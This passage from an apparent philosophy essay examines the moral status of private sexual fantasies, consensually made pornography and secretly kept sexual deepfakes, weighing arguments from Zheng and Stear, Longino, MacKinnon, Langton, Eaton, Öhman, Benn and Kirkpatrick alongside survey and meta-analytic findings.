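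Zheng and Stear's main example is blackface, but their shorter account, *Imagination and Oppression*, also mentions indulging a risqué sexual fantasy. Suppose the man in the office imagines that his colleague secretly likes being groped at work. He doesn't believe it, but he is using a stereotype that helps excuse real groping. Zheng and Stear say that imagining that women enjoy being raped would be innocent in principle, but is not in a society like ours. They count this as a flaw that other considerations can outweigh, and they don't think everyone with such a fantasy deserves blame.

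It is harder to see how this works when the imagining is private. Walkers make a path by treading the same ground, and a man pacing his own bedroom adds nothing to it. Zheng and Stear think that a shopkeeper in the segregated American South acts oppressively when he hangs a "Whites Only" sign, even if he hangs it so badly that nobody ever sees it. But the shopkeeper was trying to tell people something, and he meant it, so what he endorses can explain what is wrong with his act. A private fantasist may not be trying to tell anyone anything, and may not endorse what he imagines.

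If Zheng and Stear are right even about private fantasies, endorsement is not necessary for this kind of wrong, though it might still be sufficient for another. The man's colleague would also seem to have no more reason to complain than any other woman, since the stereotype is about all women.

### A test for endorsement

The endorsement view can separate wrongful fantasies from innocent ones only if we can tell when someone endorses what he imagines. McCormick's genie does not quite settle this, because the genie asks what the man wants. He might decline the offer for fear of losing his job, yet think he would be entitled to have his colleague. He might accept something he believes to be wrong. Or he might accept because the genie would make her want him too, and there is nothing objectionable about wishing that she did.

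It seems better to ask what he thinks is acceptable:

1. Identify what he does to her in the fantasy.
2. Suppose that he could do the same to the real woman, with whatever wishes she really has, and that nobody would punish or criticise him.
3. Ask whether he would sincerely judge this to be acceptable. If he would, he endorses it.

In the simplest version of the case, he imagines that his colleague is attracted to him and that they sleep together. In fact she is not interested. Acting this out with the real woman would mean having sex with someone who doesn't want it, which he would readily say is wrong. So he does not endorse treating her as a sexual object. The test gives the same result if he imagines overpowering her but would be appalled by doing so in reality. Bartel and Cremaldi might still advise him to stop, because the fantasy could change what he wants.

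Another man has exactly the same fantasy as in the simplest version, but he thinks that women in the office are there for men to enjoy. He refrains from touching his colleague only because he would be fired. He would judge it acceptable to act out the fantasy, so he endorses what he imagines. If Director's principle is correct, he does something wrong even though he harms nobody and nobody knows. His colleague also seems to have a complaint of the kind that Basu and Schroeder describe, since he thinks that he may use her regardless of what she wants. But he also thinks this on days when he doesn't fantasise. The wrong lies mainly in his attitude, which the fantasy gives him an opportunity to enjoy.

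Some people may have no settled answer to the question in the third step. A man may never have thought about it, or his answer may change after years of the same fantasy. In that case, Bartel and Cremaldi's worry about cultivating desires also applies to endorsement.

A critic could object that the test should be applied to the man's attitude to the fantasizing itself, rather than to the acts he imagines. He clearly thinks it acceptable to use his colleague in a fantasy without asking her. If that already treats her as a sexual object, he endorses objectification in even the gentlest fantasy. The woman on the train seemed to have a slight complaint because the man didn't care whether she minded his stare, but he was staring at her, and she could have minded it there and then. The man in the office is doing nothing to his colleague that she could ask him to stop, unless she has a say over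 what he thinks about, and if she did, he would also need her permission to imagine marrying her.

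## Pornography made with consent: what an image endorses

The man in the office keeps his fantasy to himself. Suppose a film director with similar tastes hires actors, shoots his fantasy and sells it to thousands of strangers. In the film, a boss has sex with his secretary while she protests, until it turns out that she wanted it all along. Both actors are adults who knew what they were agreeing to, and the director paid and treated them well. They agreed to the filming as well as the sex, which matters because consenting to a sexual act is not consenting to an image of it (Benn 2025, *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*).

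Real productions can be very different. Linda Marchiano, who starred in *Deep Throat* as Linda Lovelace, later described the abduction, beatings and torture behind her performance. Some feminists also doubt that women can freely consent to such work while men have so much more power. But if the actress in the office film consented freely, she has no complaint about how the director made it. If the film is still wrong, it must be because of what it conveys to other people or how it affects them.

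### Depicting and endorsing

The philosopher Helen Longino's 1980 essay *Pornography, Oppression, and Freedom* defines pornography as material that shows or describes degrading or abusive sexual behaviour in a way that endorses the degradation. Material does not count as pornography merely because it is sexually explicit or shows someone being degraded.

Strictly speaking, only people can endorse things, so saying that a film endorses the conduct it shows means, roughly, that its makers use it to present that conduct as acceptable. The director of the office film presents the secretary's pleasure as proof that the boss was right to ignore her protests. Nothing bad happens to him, nobody in the film suggests that he should have stopped, and the director shoots the scene so that viewers will share his excitement. A courtroom drama could include the same scene but condemn the boss's conduct,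 for example by cutting to the secretary giving evidence.

The philosopher A. W. Eaton likewise notes that a work can depict women desiring humiliation while presenting this as disgusting. In *A Sensible Antiporn Feminism* (2007), she judges works as a whole, so a story about a couple who take turns being dominant would not count as eroticising women's inequality, even if some of its scenes would on their own.

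What a film endorses may depend on more than its content and the director's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pornography and Censorship*, it also depends on how people interpret and use the film. A graphic documentary about the sex trade could count as pornography when someone masturbates to it, but not when a teacher shows it in a gender studies class. This is a sensible way to classify uses of a film, but it makes "endorsement" ambiguous, because the man who masturbates to the documentary may be endorsing what it shows even though its maker endorsed nothing.

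A more serious difficulty is that people can be aroused by things they don't approve of. The man in the office can enjoy imagining something he would never think acceptable, and a film may just be a fantasy that many people share. Suppose the director adds an opening scene in which a married couple agree to play boss and secretary. Viewers now have to accept only a game. Many viewers would see the film as a game even without that scene, since they know they are watching actors.

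Longino's definition therefore probably covers fewer films than it seems to. A film endorses degradation only if it invites viewers to accept something about people outside the film, such as that women who say no usually want to be overruled. Fiction can do this, just as a war novel can persuade readers that a real war was glorious. Longino thinks that pornography spreads a lie about women and compares it to libel, a comparison that makes sense only if pornography makes some claim about real women.

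The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that hardcore pornography hardly communicates and is more like a sex toy than a political pamphlet. If he is right, the director has not endorsed anything. But something can convey a message even if that is not its main purpose. An advertisement for washing powder, for example, can convey that laundry is women's work.

### MacKinnon's claim that pornography is subordination

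In 1983, MacKinnon and Dworkin drafted an ordinance for Minneapolis that defined pornography as the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women" in pictures or words. The material also had to have at least one listed feature, such as presenting women as enjoying pain or reducing them to body parts. The ordinance would not have made pornography a crime, but would have let women sue over harm they suffered in its making or through its use. Indianapolis passed a similar ordinance in 1984, and the federal courts struck it down as a violation of free speech. The appeal court accepted that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, but said this only showed how powerful pornography is as speech.

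MacKinnon's claim was stronger than the court supposed. She thinks pornography both causes men to subordinate women and is itself subordination. It presents rape and harassment as ordinary sex, she argues, so people stop recognising the harm as harm. If she is right, the speech is itself the injury, and the court could not treat that injury as a side effect. *What Are Oppressive Acts?* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, explains that her view makes pornography harder to defend on free speech grounds.

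In *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), Rae Langton tried to explain how a picture could be an act of subordination, using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between three things a speaker does. When a tennis umpire calls "Out!", she utters words with a certain meaning, which Austin calls a locutionary act. In saying them, she rules that the point is over, which is an illocutionary act. By saying them, she may also infuriate the player, which is a perlocutionary act. The player's fury is an effect of the call, whereas making the call *is* giving the ruling.

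One of Langton's examples is a legislator in apartheid South Africa who declares that black people may not vote. This may have the effect of keeping them away from the polls, but in saying it he also takes away their right to vote. Her argument about pornography goes roughly like this:

1. Speech subordinates people if it unfairly ranks them as inferior, legitimates discrimination against them or deprives them of important powers.
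2. Speech can do these things only if the speaker has authority over the matter in question. A spectator who shouts "Out!" does not end the point.
3. Some pornography ranks women as sexual objects and legitimates sexual violence against them.
4. Pornographers have authority over sex, at least for the boys and men who learn from pornography how sex is done.
5. Some pornography therefore subordinates women.

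Langton also argues that pornography can silence women. If a man has learned to hear "no" as part of sexual play, a woman who says it to him has not managed to refuse sex. He may understand the word but not recognise that she means it as a refusal.

### Whether pornographers have authority

The fourth step has attracted much of the criticism. Boys also hear about sex from churches, schools, parents and the law, and most of these disapprove of pornography. Langton replies that pornographers don't need everyone's respect, just as an umpire doesn't need respect outside tennis. Her argument depends on whether their audience treats them as authorities on sex, which she regards as an empirical question.

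In *Pornographies*, Green objects that Langton considers only heterosexual pornography. Langton says that "pornography's voice is the voice of the ruling power". This is hard to believe of gay men's pornography, whose makers belong to a minority and have faced a disproportionate number of prosecutions. Its content also does not obviously subordinate women, since it usually does not show any.

MacKinnon and Dworkin tried to cover gay pornography by including men who are used "in the place of women", which seems to assume that one man in each scene must be playing the woman. Green replies that it is often impossible to say which man that is, for example when two men are kissing, and that the men often swap roles. He adds that a picture can harm women by conveying that they may be subordinated, but only if its audience takes it that way. Straight men may see one of the partners as the woman,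 but they are not the ones who buy gay pornography.

The kind of authority boys give to pornographers also seems important. A boy might trust pornography as he would trust an encyclopedia, and come to believe that women like being overruled. But an encyclopedia doesn't make its statements true, and pornography likewise doesn't make it permissible to overrule a woman. An umpire's rulings do change what players may do, but pornographers hold no such office. They may be more like fashion editors, who can make a coat unfashionable by declaring it so, provided enough people follow them.

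If that comparison is right, Langton's argument may work for pornography as a whole, but it then depends on what audiences do. A fashion editor with no readers can't make anything unfashionable, and the office film could not lower women's standing if neither it nor films like it changed how anyone treated women. Cynthia Stark, whom Eaton discusses, similarly thinks MacKinnon's claim that pornography is subordination reduces to the claim that it causes harmful attitudes and conduct.

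Drabek (2016), in *Pornographic Subordination, Power, and Feminist Alternatives*, also relies on social conditions, but not on content. He argues that pornography subordinates women by classifying them with labels that connect to existing structures of oppression. If he is right, even a film with an innocent story could subordinate women through the category a website lists it under.

### Eaton's causal argument

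Eaton drops the claim that pornography is itself subordination, and argues instead that it harms women through the people who watch it. She limits the argument to what she calls inegalitarian pornography, meaning sexually explicit works that, taken as a whole, eroticise relations in which women are unequal to men. Such works need not be violent, and violent ones need not be inegalitarian. Her argument runs as follows:

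1. Women suffer many disadvantages compared with men, and this is a grave injustice.
2. This inequality is not inevitable, because upbringing, violence and many kinds of representation help to sustain it.
3. Many people find aspects of the inequality sexually attractive, and representations encourage this too.
4. Eroticising inequality is an especially effective way of sustaining it. It makes the inequality enjoyable, gives women a reason to want to fit in with it, and enlists desires that people can rarely reason themselves out of.
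5. Inegalitarian pornography eroticises inequality, both by showing women who enjoy being subordinated and by presenting this in a way meant to arouse.
6. It therefore leads its audience to take on inegalitarian attitudes, which harm women.

Eaton supports the last step with an idea that goes back to Aristotle, that responding to a story trains our emotions. If a novel can improve someone's character by getting him to pity the right people, a film should be able to damage it by getting him to enjoy the wrong things. Sex therapists seem to assume something similar when they prescribe pornography to reshape their patients' desires. Liao and Protasi develop the comparison in *The Fictional Character of Pornography* (2013) by treating pornographic works as fictions that prompt people to imagine things.

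Deborah Cameron and Elizabeth Frazer object to this kind of causal claim. According to a summary on a Middlebury College course blog, they think MacKinnon and Dworkin overlook men's ability to interpret pornography as an inaccurate picture of relations between the sexes, rather than simply copy what they see. This is a good objection to the idea that pornography works like a drug, but it does less damage to Eaton's argument, which compares pornography to smoking. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Pornography could similarly make sexist attitudes more common even though many men who watch it are unaffected.

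A small effect would also matter if enough people watched. Suppose that ten million men watch inegalitarian pornography, and that this raises from 10 to 11 per cent the proportion who think women enjoy being forced. Another 100,000 men would then believe this, though nobody could tell which men had changed their minds.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (no relation to Andrea) accepts that pornography objectifies women but denies that it is the main obstacle to their equality. Eaton can agree, since she lists pornography as one influence among several, along with religion, advertising and the division of housework. Andrew Altman defends a right to pornography as part of a right to sexual autonomy. His argument concerns what the state may prevent. A man may have a right to make or watch the office film even if it is wrong to do so.

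### What the studies have found

To test Eaton's argument properly, researchers would have to compare viewers of inegalitarian pornography with viewers of egalitarian pornography, record how much they watch, and separate the effects of pornography from the tastes that lead people to choose it. Most studies have not done this.

A review published by the British government, *The relationship between pornography use and harmful sexual attitudes and behaviours*, examined 19 academic papers from a shortlist of 72. It found substantial evidence that pornography use is associated with harmful attitudes and behaviour towards women, especially when the pornography is violent, but cautioned that human behaviour does not follow a simple model of cause and effect.

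The association between men's use of pornography and attitudes supporting violence against women is fairly weak. Hald, Malamuth and Yuen (2010), in *Pornography and Attitudes Supporting Violence Against Women*, combined nine non-experimental studies of men, with a total of 2,309 participants. The correlation between pornography use and these attitudes was 0.18, so differences in use accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in attitudes. The correlation was 0.24 for violent pornography and 0.13 for non-violent pornography.

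Experiments avoid the problem that men with sexist attitudes may seek out sexist films. Hald and Malamuth (2015), in *Experimental Effects of Exposure to Pornography*, randomly assigned 200 young Danish adults to watch non-violent pornography or other material. They found that pornography increased support for violence against women only among men who scored low on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes kindness and sympathy.

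Behaviour is harder to study. Experimenters can measure whether students give someone more electric shocks after watching pornography, but Barker (2015), in *Asking whether porn causes sexual violence is the wrong question*, doubts that such findings tell us what people do outside the laboratory. Two reviews of research on sexual aggression also disagree. Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression in General Population Studies*, combined 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who used more pornography were more likely to be sexually aggressive. The link appeared both in studies that followed people over time and in those that questioned them once.

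Ferguson and Hartley (2022), in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, found no association between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression, and only a weak one for violent pornography. They could not tell whether violent pornography made men aggressive or aggressive men preferred it. Better-designed studies tended to find less evidence of a link, and sexual aggression tended to fall in places where pornography became more available. That fall would be surprising if pornography were a major cause of assaults, but it does not show that pornography prevents them, since many other things changed at the same time.

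These results give some support to the claim that violent pornography worsens some men's attitudes, but very little to the claim that pornography in general makes men violent. They are less relevant to Eaton's own hypothesis, because researchers usually separate violent from non-violent films, whereas she separates inegalitarian from egalitarian ones. These researchers might well class the office film as non-violent. Boyle (2000), in *The pornography debates*, calls this kind of research "a dubious ally" for feminists who oppose pornography. Anyone who objects to pornography only because of its effects would have to withdraw the objection if those effects turned out not to exist.

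### Using pictures as women

Some philosophers have looked for an objection that does not depend on effects and would apply whatever the film's story. MacKinnon describes pornography as sex between real men and unreal women, and says that through it "the human becomes a thing". The philosopher Melinda Vadas defended this idea in 2005. She defines pornography as anything manufactured to satisfy sexual desire through its sexual use as a woman. Her argument is roughly this:

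1. Sexual desire is an appetite, like thirst. A picture of water cannot quench thirst, so something that satisfies sexual desire cannot be a mere picture of a woman.
2. A man who uses pornography sexually is therefore using it *as* a woman, and in the relevant sense it is one. Langton makes a similar point about a paper gun, which would be a real gun and not a model if it could do what guns do.
3. The category of women now includes things that are not people and cannot consent.
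4. Being a person is therefore no longer part of being a woman, and consent is no longer essential to sex with women.

The first two steps are hard to accept. Pornography may just help a man to satisfy himself, in which case he doesn't need the picture to be a woman. And using a tennis racket as a guitar does not make it a guitar. Even if the picture did count as a woman, it would not follow that we could treat every woman as we treat the picture. We owe humans and sponges very different things, although both are animals.

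Langton also offers a causal version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. She suggests that, as a matter of human psychology, men who use pornography as if it were a woman tend to use real women as objects. This is easier to understand than Vadas's argument, but it needs the same sort of evidence as Eaton's.

In *On Treating Things as People*, Saul (2006) uses the history of the vibrator to argue that the link between treating things as people and treating people as things is more complicated than Vadas and Langton suppose. On her analysis, to treat a picture as a woman is to treat it as serving one of a woman's functions. A man can do this only if he thinks that women have functions, such as satisfying men. A man who masturbates to a film need not think this, just as someone who uses a vibrator need not think that men have the function of satisfying others.

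If he does think so, he already objectifies women and would still do so if he threw the film away. So the wrong in such cases is the view of women he brings to the film, and using the film does not by itself commit him to that view.

### Endorsement without effects

The filmmaker who made the office film might hold the same view and mean his film to recommend it. Suppose he does, but a fire destroys every copy before anyone sees it. The film harms nobody and changes nobody's standing. Director's principle that it is wrong to endorse immoral ideas implies that he has still done something wrong, like the man who tells a Holocaust joke in an empty room. This seems right, because he didn't just hold a nasty opinion but worked for weeks to persuade other people of it.

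If so, endorsement can be a wrong by itself, but it seems a rather small one until we add the social setting. If a director made a film recommending that left-handed people be everyone else's sexual servants, he would be endorsing something just as bad, but left-handed people would probably find the film more bizarre than threatening. Hardly anyone thinks of them that way, and no employer would treat them worse because of the film. The office film, if released, repeats something that real harassers say in their own defence. A director who sells his fantasy to thousands of people may well add to the path that Zheng and Stear describe, which the private fantasist did not.

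The social setting also helps determine what a film endorses. In a society where everyone took for granted that "no" means no, viewers might assume that the secretary and her boss had agreed on a game. The director could then shoot the same scenes without recommending anything objectionable.

A film can also be wrong because of its effects, even if it endorses nothing. Suppose the director includes the opening scene with the married couple, knowing that most viewers will skip it and that some will conclude that women like to be overruled. He spreads that belief without endorsing it, and women who suffer as a result have grounds to complain.

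The actress's consent does not answer these complaints. Vince (2021), in *Harmful and Harmless Objectification and Pornography*, argues that objectification is not harmful in itself but becomes so in certain conditions, such as when it is non-consensual or when it trades on stereotypes or reinforces oppression. The office film could meet the second condition even though the actress consented. She can permit the director to use her body and image, but she cannot give him permission on behalf of other women to tell his audience that women's refusals don't count.

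## The deepfake that its maker keeps secret

The actress in the office film chose to appear in it. A man with a computer can now put a woman in such a film without asking her. A sexual deepfake is a realistic image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows an identifiable real person in a sexual way. (The word combines "fake" with "deep learning", the type of AI that people first used to put one person's face on another's body.)

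People who object to sexual deepfakes usually have in mind what happens when others see them. The philosopher Carl Öhman imagines one that only its maker will ever see. A puts pictures and videos of herself online. B uses a deep-learning program to turn them into a pornographic video in which the performer has her face, though he knows she would disapprove. A can never find out about the video, and B can never pass it on to anyone.

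Öhman expects most people to say that B does something wrong. But most people also accept ordinary sexual fantasies, and B's video seems to be little more than a fantasy with a sharper picture. Öhman calls this the pervert's dilemma, and it consists of three claims:

1. It is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent.
2. It is normally permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent.
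3. If the person can never find out and nobody else can ever see the video, there is no morally relevant difference between making it and having the fantasy.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. The third implies that B's video and a fantasy with the same content are either both wrong or both permissible, but the video is wrong according to the first claim and the fantasy is permissible according to the second. The word "normally" doesn't remove the contradiction, because we can suppose that the video shows something unobjectionable, such as A having sex with a partner she likes.

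The third claim is harder to dismiss than it looks. Making a video may take more effort than daydreaming, but nobody thinks a fantasy becomes wrong because someone spent weeks perfecting it, and a program may produce the video with one click. The video also exists as a file and not just a thought, but it isn't obvious why that should matter if only B can open it.

### Denying that B does wrong

The simplest solution is to give up the first claim, at least for B's video. The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins come close to doing so. They think that people who distribute sexual deepfakes violate a right against tampering with someone's social identity, and a video that nobody else sees does not tamper with it. Kirkpatrick quotes their conclusion that it is "not obvious" that someone who makes such a video solely for himself does anything inherently wrong, though they still find it worrying.

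The blog post *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020) questions whether we can trust our reaction to B. Every real deepfake is a file that someone could share or use to humiliate the person it shows. The blogger suspects that B's video might seem less objectionable without that danger, but sees little practical use in debating a technology that does not exist.

The complaint about practical use misses the case's purpose, which is to separate considerations that nearly always occur together. The doubt about our reactions is more serious, since readers may still be responding to the risk of a leak. Removing the risk removes most of the blame from the drunk driver on a private track but little from the perfect voyeur, and it is hard to say which of them B resembles.

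### What people say when asked

Öhman admits that he has no data on what most people think about B. Several surveys have since asked about making deepfakes separately from sharing them, though none has tested exactly his case.

The most detailed study is *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 315 American adults recruited through an online research platform. Each respondent read three short scenarios from a set of 18. In every scenario, someone uses AI to make a video of the respondent, who does not know it exists. The maker is either an intimate partner or a stranger, and wants to harm the respondent, to entertain or to get sexual pleasure. The video shows the respondent performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something. Respondents judged how acceptable it was to make the video, to share it privately or publicly, to pass it on and to go looking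 for it.

In the median scenario, about 90 per cent of respondents called making the video somewhat or totally unacceptable, and about 94 per cent said the same of sharing it privately and of sharing it publicly. Only 53 per cent said the same of looking for it. The odds of a more favourable rating were about half as high for private sharing as for making the video, and about a quarter as high for public sharing.

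Those figures include the sports videos, which respondents minded much less. The sexual video they tolerated most was one that a partner makes for his or her own sexual pleasure, and 82 per cent still found it unacceptable to make. Of 154 people who considered a sexual video by a partner, 116 thought it totally acceptable for a couple to make real intimate pictures by agreement, but none thought it totally acceptable for the partner to make the deepfake.

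Brigham and colleagues did not tell respondents that the video could never leak, so this gives the first claim less support than it seems to. One person wrote of a partner's sexual video, "As long as it doesn't get shared I think it's ok." Another objected that "my body and how it looks belongs to me", which has nothing to do with sharing. A third disliked a stranger making such a video but compared it to the stranger's fantasising, writing or drawing, which nobody can stop. That respondent seems to have reached something like Öhman's third claim unprompted.

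Respondents also considered the maker's purpose when judging the making of the video. The odds of a more favourable rating were about seven times as high if the maker wanted sexual pleasure as if the maker wanted to do harm. Purpose made no clear difference to how they judged sharing the video. People therefore seem to regard the pursuit of sexual pleasure as a partial excuse for making a deepfake, but not for sharing it.

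*'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) reports similar results from a much larger survey of 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned sexual deepfakes but found those made only for personal use less unacceptable than those meant for distribution. They also judged deepfakes of intimate partners more harshly than deepfakes of celebrities. This need not conflict with the relative tolerance of partners among the American respondents discussed above, who were judging videos of themselves and comparing a partner with a stranger as the maker.

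Crest Advisory asked 1,700 people in England and Wales about the legal and moral acceptability of "viewing, sharing, creating or selling" sexual deepfakes, and about a quarter were accepting or neutral. The result isn't useful here because it doesn't separate views about B, who keeps the deepfake secret, from views about people who sell such videos for profit.

Most people who have considered the question therefore reject making a deepfake and keeping it private, though less firmly than they reject sharing one. They may object partly to the harm and partly to something else, but it is equally plausible that they object only to harm and assume that private videos sometimes get out. A better test would be to tell half the respondents that the maker had deleted the video before anyone else could see it, and compare their answers with those of the rest.

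### Deepfakes as part of a practice

Someone who judges lustful thoughts as strictly as deeds could instead give up the second claim and condemn both B and the man in the office. Few philosophers who write about deepfakes want to do this. If they condemn the video but not the fantasy, they have to reject the third claim and find a difference between the two.

Öhman's own answer is that we can see the difference only if we describe enough of the situation. He borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of a level of abstraction, which is roughly a choice about which facts to include in a description. Philosophical Disquisitions explains that two people may be alike when described only as human beings, yet have different duties once described as members of the same family. Similarly, a racial insult might do nothing to a man who shrugs it off, and still harm his ethnic group.

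Öhman sees no difference between the video and a fantasy if we describe only A and B. But real deepfakes belong to a practice that consists mostly of men making sexual videos of women. Benn cites a 2019 study by the security company Deeptrace, which found that 96 per cent of deepfakes were pornographic, and that 99 per cent of those put women's faces on the performers. Öhman thinks the practice as a whole helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single video does. Fantasies can be sexist too, but people of both sexes have them, and fantasising does not depend on inequality. So Öhman applies the third claim to an isolated video but not to the practice.

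It is hard to see what B contributes to this practice. The blogger points out that whether deepfakes help to oppress women depends on how people share them and use them as weapons. B, like the private fantasist, can do neither.

The answer also makes a lot depend on B's choice of medium. Öhman considers a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen during the day. Öhman thinks these drawings lack the social meaning of deepfakes because men do not commonly use such drawings to keep women down. The blogger replies that the same sexist ideas may motivate the drawings, in which case an argument that condemns the video should probably condemn them too.

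Kirkpatrick's example of a rich, white, heterosexual man is a more direct test, because B apparently wrongs him too. Öhman could answer that the wrong is smaller, and he does think a pornographic deepfake of a famous actress is worse than one of a powerful male politician.

In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia computer-generated nude images of men or women and asked about the harm of making and of sharing them. (The psychologist Asia Eaton led this study, not the philosopher A. W. Eaton.) Participants thought that both acts harmed female victims more than male ones, which is some evidence that the public sees women as worse affected. But they were comparing degrees of harm, and B's video harms nobody. The study therefore gives Öhman some support on how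 serious real cases are, but doesn't help settle whether B wrongs the rich man at all.

Even when the person depicted is a woman, she has no special complaint against the practice, since every woman can object to it on the same grounds. Benn sympathises with such arguments but thinks they leave out the person whose face the maker used.

### Images of us

Benn rejects the third claim because B makes an image of A, and sexual images need the consent of the people they show. Her argument goes roughly like this:

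1. Making a sexual image of someone requires that person's consent.
2. An image can be of someone because it looks like her or because it has a material connection to her.
3. Both connections can survive the changes that turn a photograph into a deepfake.
4. Adding sexual content to an innocent photograph can turn it into pornography.
5. B therefore needed A's consent, and he wrongs her by making the video without it.

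Benn supports the first step by separating the ethics of an act from the ethics of recording it. A witness may testify in an English court, but nobody may photograph her while she does. Conversely, photographing wrongful police violence is often right. A couple who have sex in a rented flat do nothing wrong, but whoever installed the hidden camera that films them wrongs them.

The first of the two connections is identifiability, meaning that people can recognise A in B's video. Benn thinks this alone would cover almost all sexual deepfakes, but that resemblance matters only because of where the image came from. She uses Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, so it has not depicted him.

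A photograph has a material connection to whatever was in front of the camera. A blurred photograph of your feet is still a photograph of you, even if you couldn't recognise them. Susan Sontag suggested that we would prefer a faded photograph of Shakespeare to a magnificent portrait, because having the photograph would be like having a nail from the True Cross.

Benn argues that there is no sharp line between photographs and doctored images. Victorian studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists, and some phones now apply a filter before taking the picture, so no unaltered original exists. A picture's connection to the photograph it draws on can presumably become too weak to require consent. For example, your consent may not be necessary if someone takes a single pixel from your photograph to set the skin colour in a sexual picture. Benn leaves open where the limit lies.

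The fourth step relies on Michael Rea's account of pornography, in which whether an image is pornography depends on how its intended audience will use it. A nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was not pornography in *Life* magazine, but would have been in *Hustler*. B likewise takes holiday pictures that were not pornography and puts them in a context where they are pornography.

Benn rejects the possible objection that A agreed to all sorts of uses when she accepted a website's terms and conditions. She argues that this consent is only nominal, since hardly anyone understands those terms or can realistically refuse them. She also thinks that sexual consent works differently from other kinds. If you are unconscious, someone you have nominated can agree to surgery for you, but not to sex or to a pornographic film.

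Benn considers two other explanations of A's complaint, defamation and privacy. Defamation requires a lie that damages someone's public reputation by presenting her as depraved or ridiculous. B tells nobody anything, and sex with a willing partner is neither depraved nor ridiculous. Brigham and colleagues mention a study in which labelling deepfakes as fake reduced the harm people saw in non-sexual ones but not in sexual ones. This suggests that people's main objection to sexual deepfakes is not that viewers might believe them.

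Privacy seems closer, although the video only appears to show A's body and sex life. The photographs were public and nonsexual, and B invented the rest, so in Benn's words "the violation is merely simulated". She adds that a loss of privacy wrongs us only if we have not agreed to it, which brings us back to consent.

This account explains clearly why A, and not just women in general, can object to the video, but its comparison with fantasy is weak. A fantasist's mental image also resembles a real woman, at least to him, and may come from a photograph of her. If those connections were enough to require consent, the man in the office would need his colleague's consent. Replying that other people cannot look at or use a mental image does not seem to help, because nobody else can look at B's video either.

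### Authority over one's image

Kirkpatrick tries to explain the difference using Owens's idea that it is good for us to have authority over what others may do. He applies this idea to our faces and voices, which programs can now use to make new performances. He thinks we have a right to decide whether anyone uses them this way, because each of us has an interest in being the only author of our own actions and performances.

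American law already recognises something similar in commerce. When a broadcaster filmed and televised a man's "human cannonball" act without his permission, the Supreme Court upheld his right to control publicity. Kirkpatrick finds this right too narrow because it mainly protects people's earnings, and B is not trying to sell anything.

Kirkpatrick explains his wider right with an example of a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and means to pay. Before she can, B steals her chequebook, forges her signature on a cheque for exactly £50, and cashes it. B receives only what A owes him, but he wrongs her, because it was for her to authorise the payment. Kirkpatrick thinks B would have wronged her even if a fatal accident had stopped him from cashing the cheque.

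Kirkpatrick compares this to a deepfake of a pornographic performer. Someone hires a body double to re-enact one of the performer's scenes frame by frame, then uses deep learning to replace the double's face with the performer's. Nobody could tell the result from the original, which the performer chose to release. Viewers learn nothing new from the copy and form no false beliefs about what the performer has done. Kirkpatrick thinks the maker still wrongs the performer by forging a performance. If he is right, the wrong is not a matter of spreading falsehoods or exposing secrets.

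These examples are less like B's secret video than they seem. Someone who forges A's cheque wants the bank to act as though it came from her, so even a forgery that the bank spots is an attempt to use her authority. The performer's duplicate scene also differs from B's video, at least if its maker releases it, because viewers may then take it for the performer's work. A closer comparison would be someone who copies A's signature on scrap paper and puts it in a drawer, intending never to show it to anyone. Few people would say that he wrongs her. B's video seems much worse than the copied signature, presumably because it is sexual, and the idea of authorship does not account for that.

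Kirkpatrick also has to avoid condemning ordinary uses of people's pictures, and he considers four:

- A customer shows a hairdresser a stranger's photograph.
- A hobbyist copies a public photograph of a celebrity in a realistic oil painting.
- An animator draws a crude caricature of a politician in embarrassing situations.
- Someone uses a yearbook photograph to prompt a sexual fantasy.

Kirkpatrick thinks that the painter, the animator and the fantasist do not wrong the person they portray or imagine. The painter and the animator *depict* people, interpreting how someone looks through their own skill and perception. A deep-learning program *simulates* someone by processing data from her face into a performance she never gave. Kirkpatrick does not count the fantasist's private thoughts as uses of a person's image. B's video differs from a fantasy because it exists outside his head.

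But suppose a painter spends a year using A's public photographs to paint her in a sexual scene, so exactly that nobody could tell the painting from a photograph, and then locks it away. His own labour produced every part of it, so by Kirkpatrick's main criterion it is a depiction and A's authority remains intact. But A would surely object to the painting for much the same reasons as she would object to the video, so it would be odd for the moral verdict to depend entirely on whether he used a brush.

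Kirkpatrick also says that a deepfake removes the visible distance between the artist's canvas and the subject's body. The photorealistic painting removes that distance too, so it is wrong by this criterion but not by the first. If he counts the painting as a simulation, the wrong depends on how real a picture looks, and no longer on the use of anyone's data. He could instead say that the painting is wrong for some other reason, since he claims only that violating someone's authority is *part* of what makes deepfakes wrong. But that other reason may also explain most of what is wrong with B's video.

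Benn avoids this difficulty because her account also covers sexual images that are made without a photograph but are meant to make a particular person identifiable. Whether such an image is painted or made with a program therefore matters much less. But she presumably also has to object to the quick erotic sketch that a man makes from memory and throws away, which many people would consider no worse than a fantasy.

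### The video of A eating an apple

B would also need A's permission, on Kirkpatrick's view, to make a secret deepfake of her eating an apple. Hardly anyone would think this as bad as the pornographic one. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, turns this difference into a problem for people who accept online sex work. (OnlyFans is a website where people sell pictures and videos of themselves to subscribers, often sexual ones.)

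Räsänen compares two men who each make a deepfake of a woman without her consent and share it online. Alex's deepfake of Bella is sexual, while Charlie's deepfake of Diane is not. Alex seems to have acted worse. Since the only difference is that his video is sexual, something about sex, beyond the lack of consent, must explain why.

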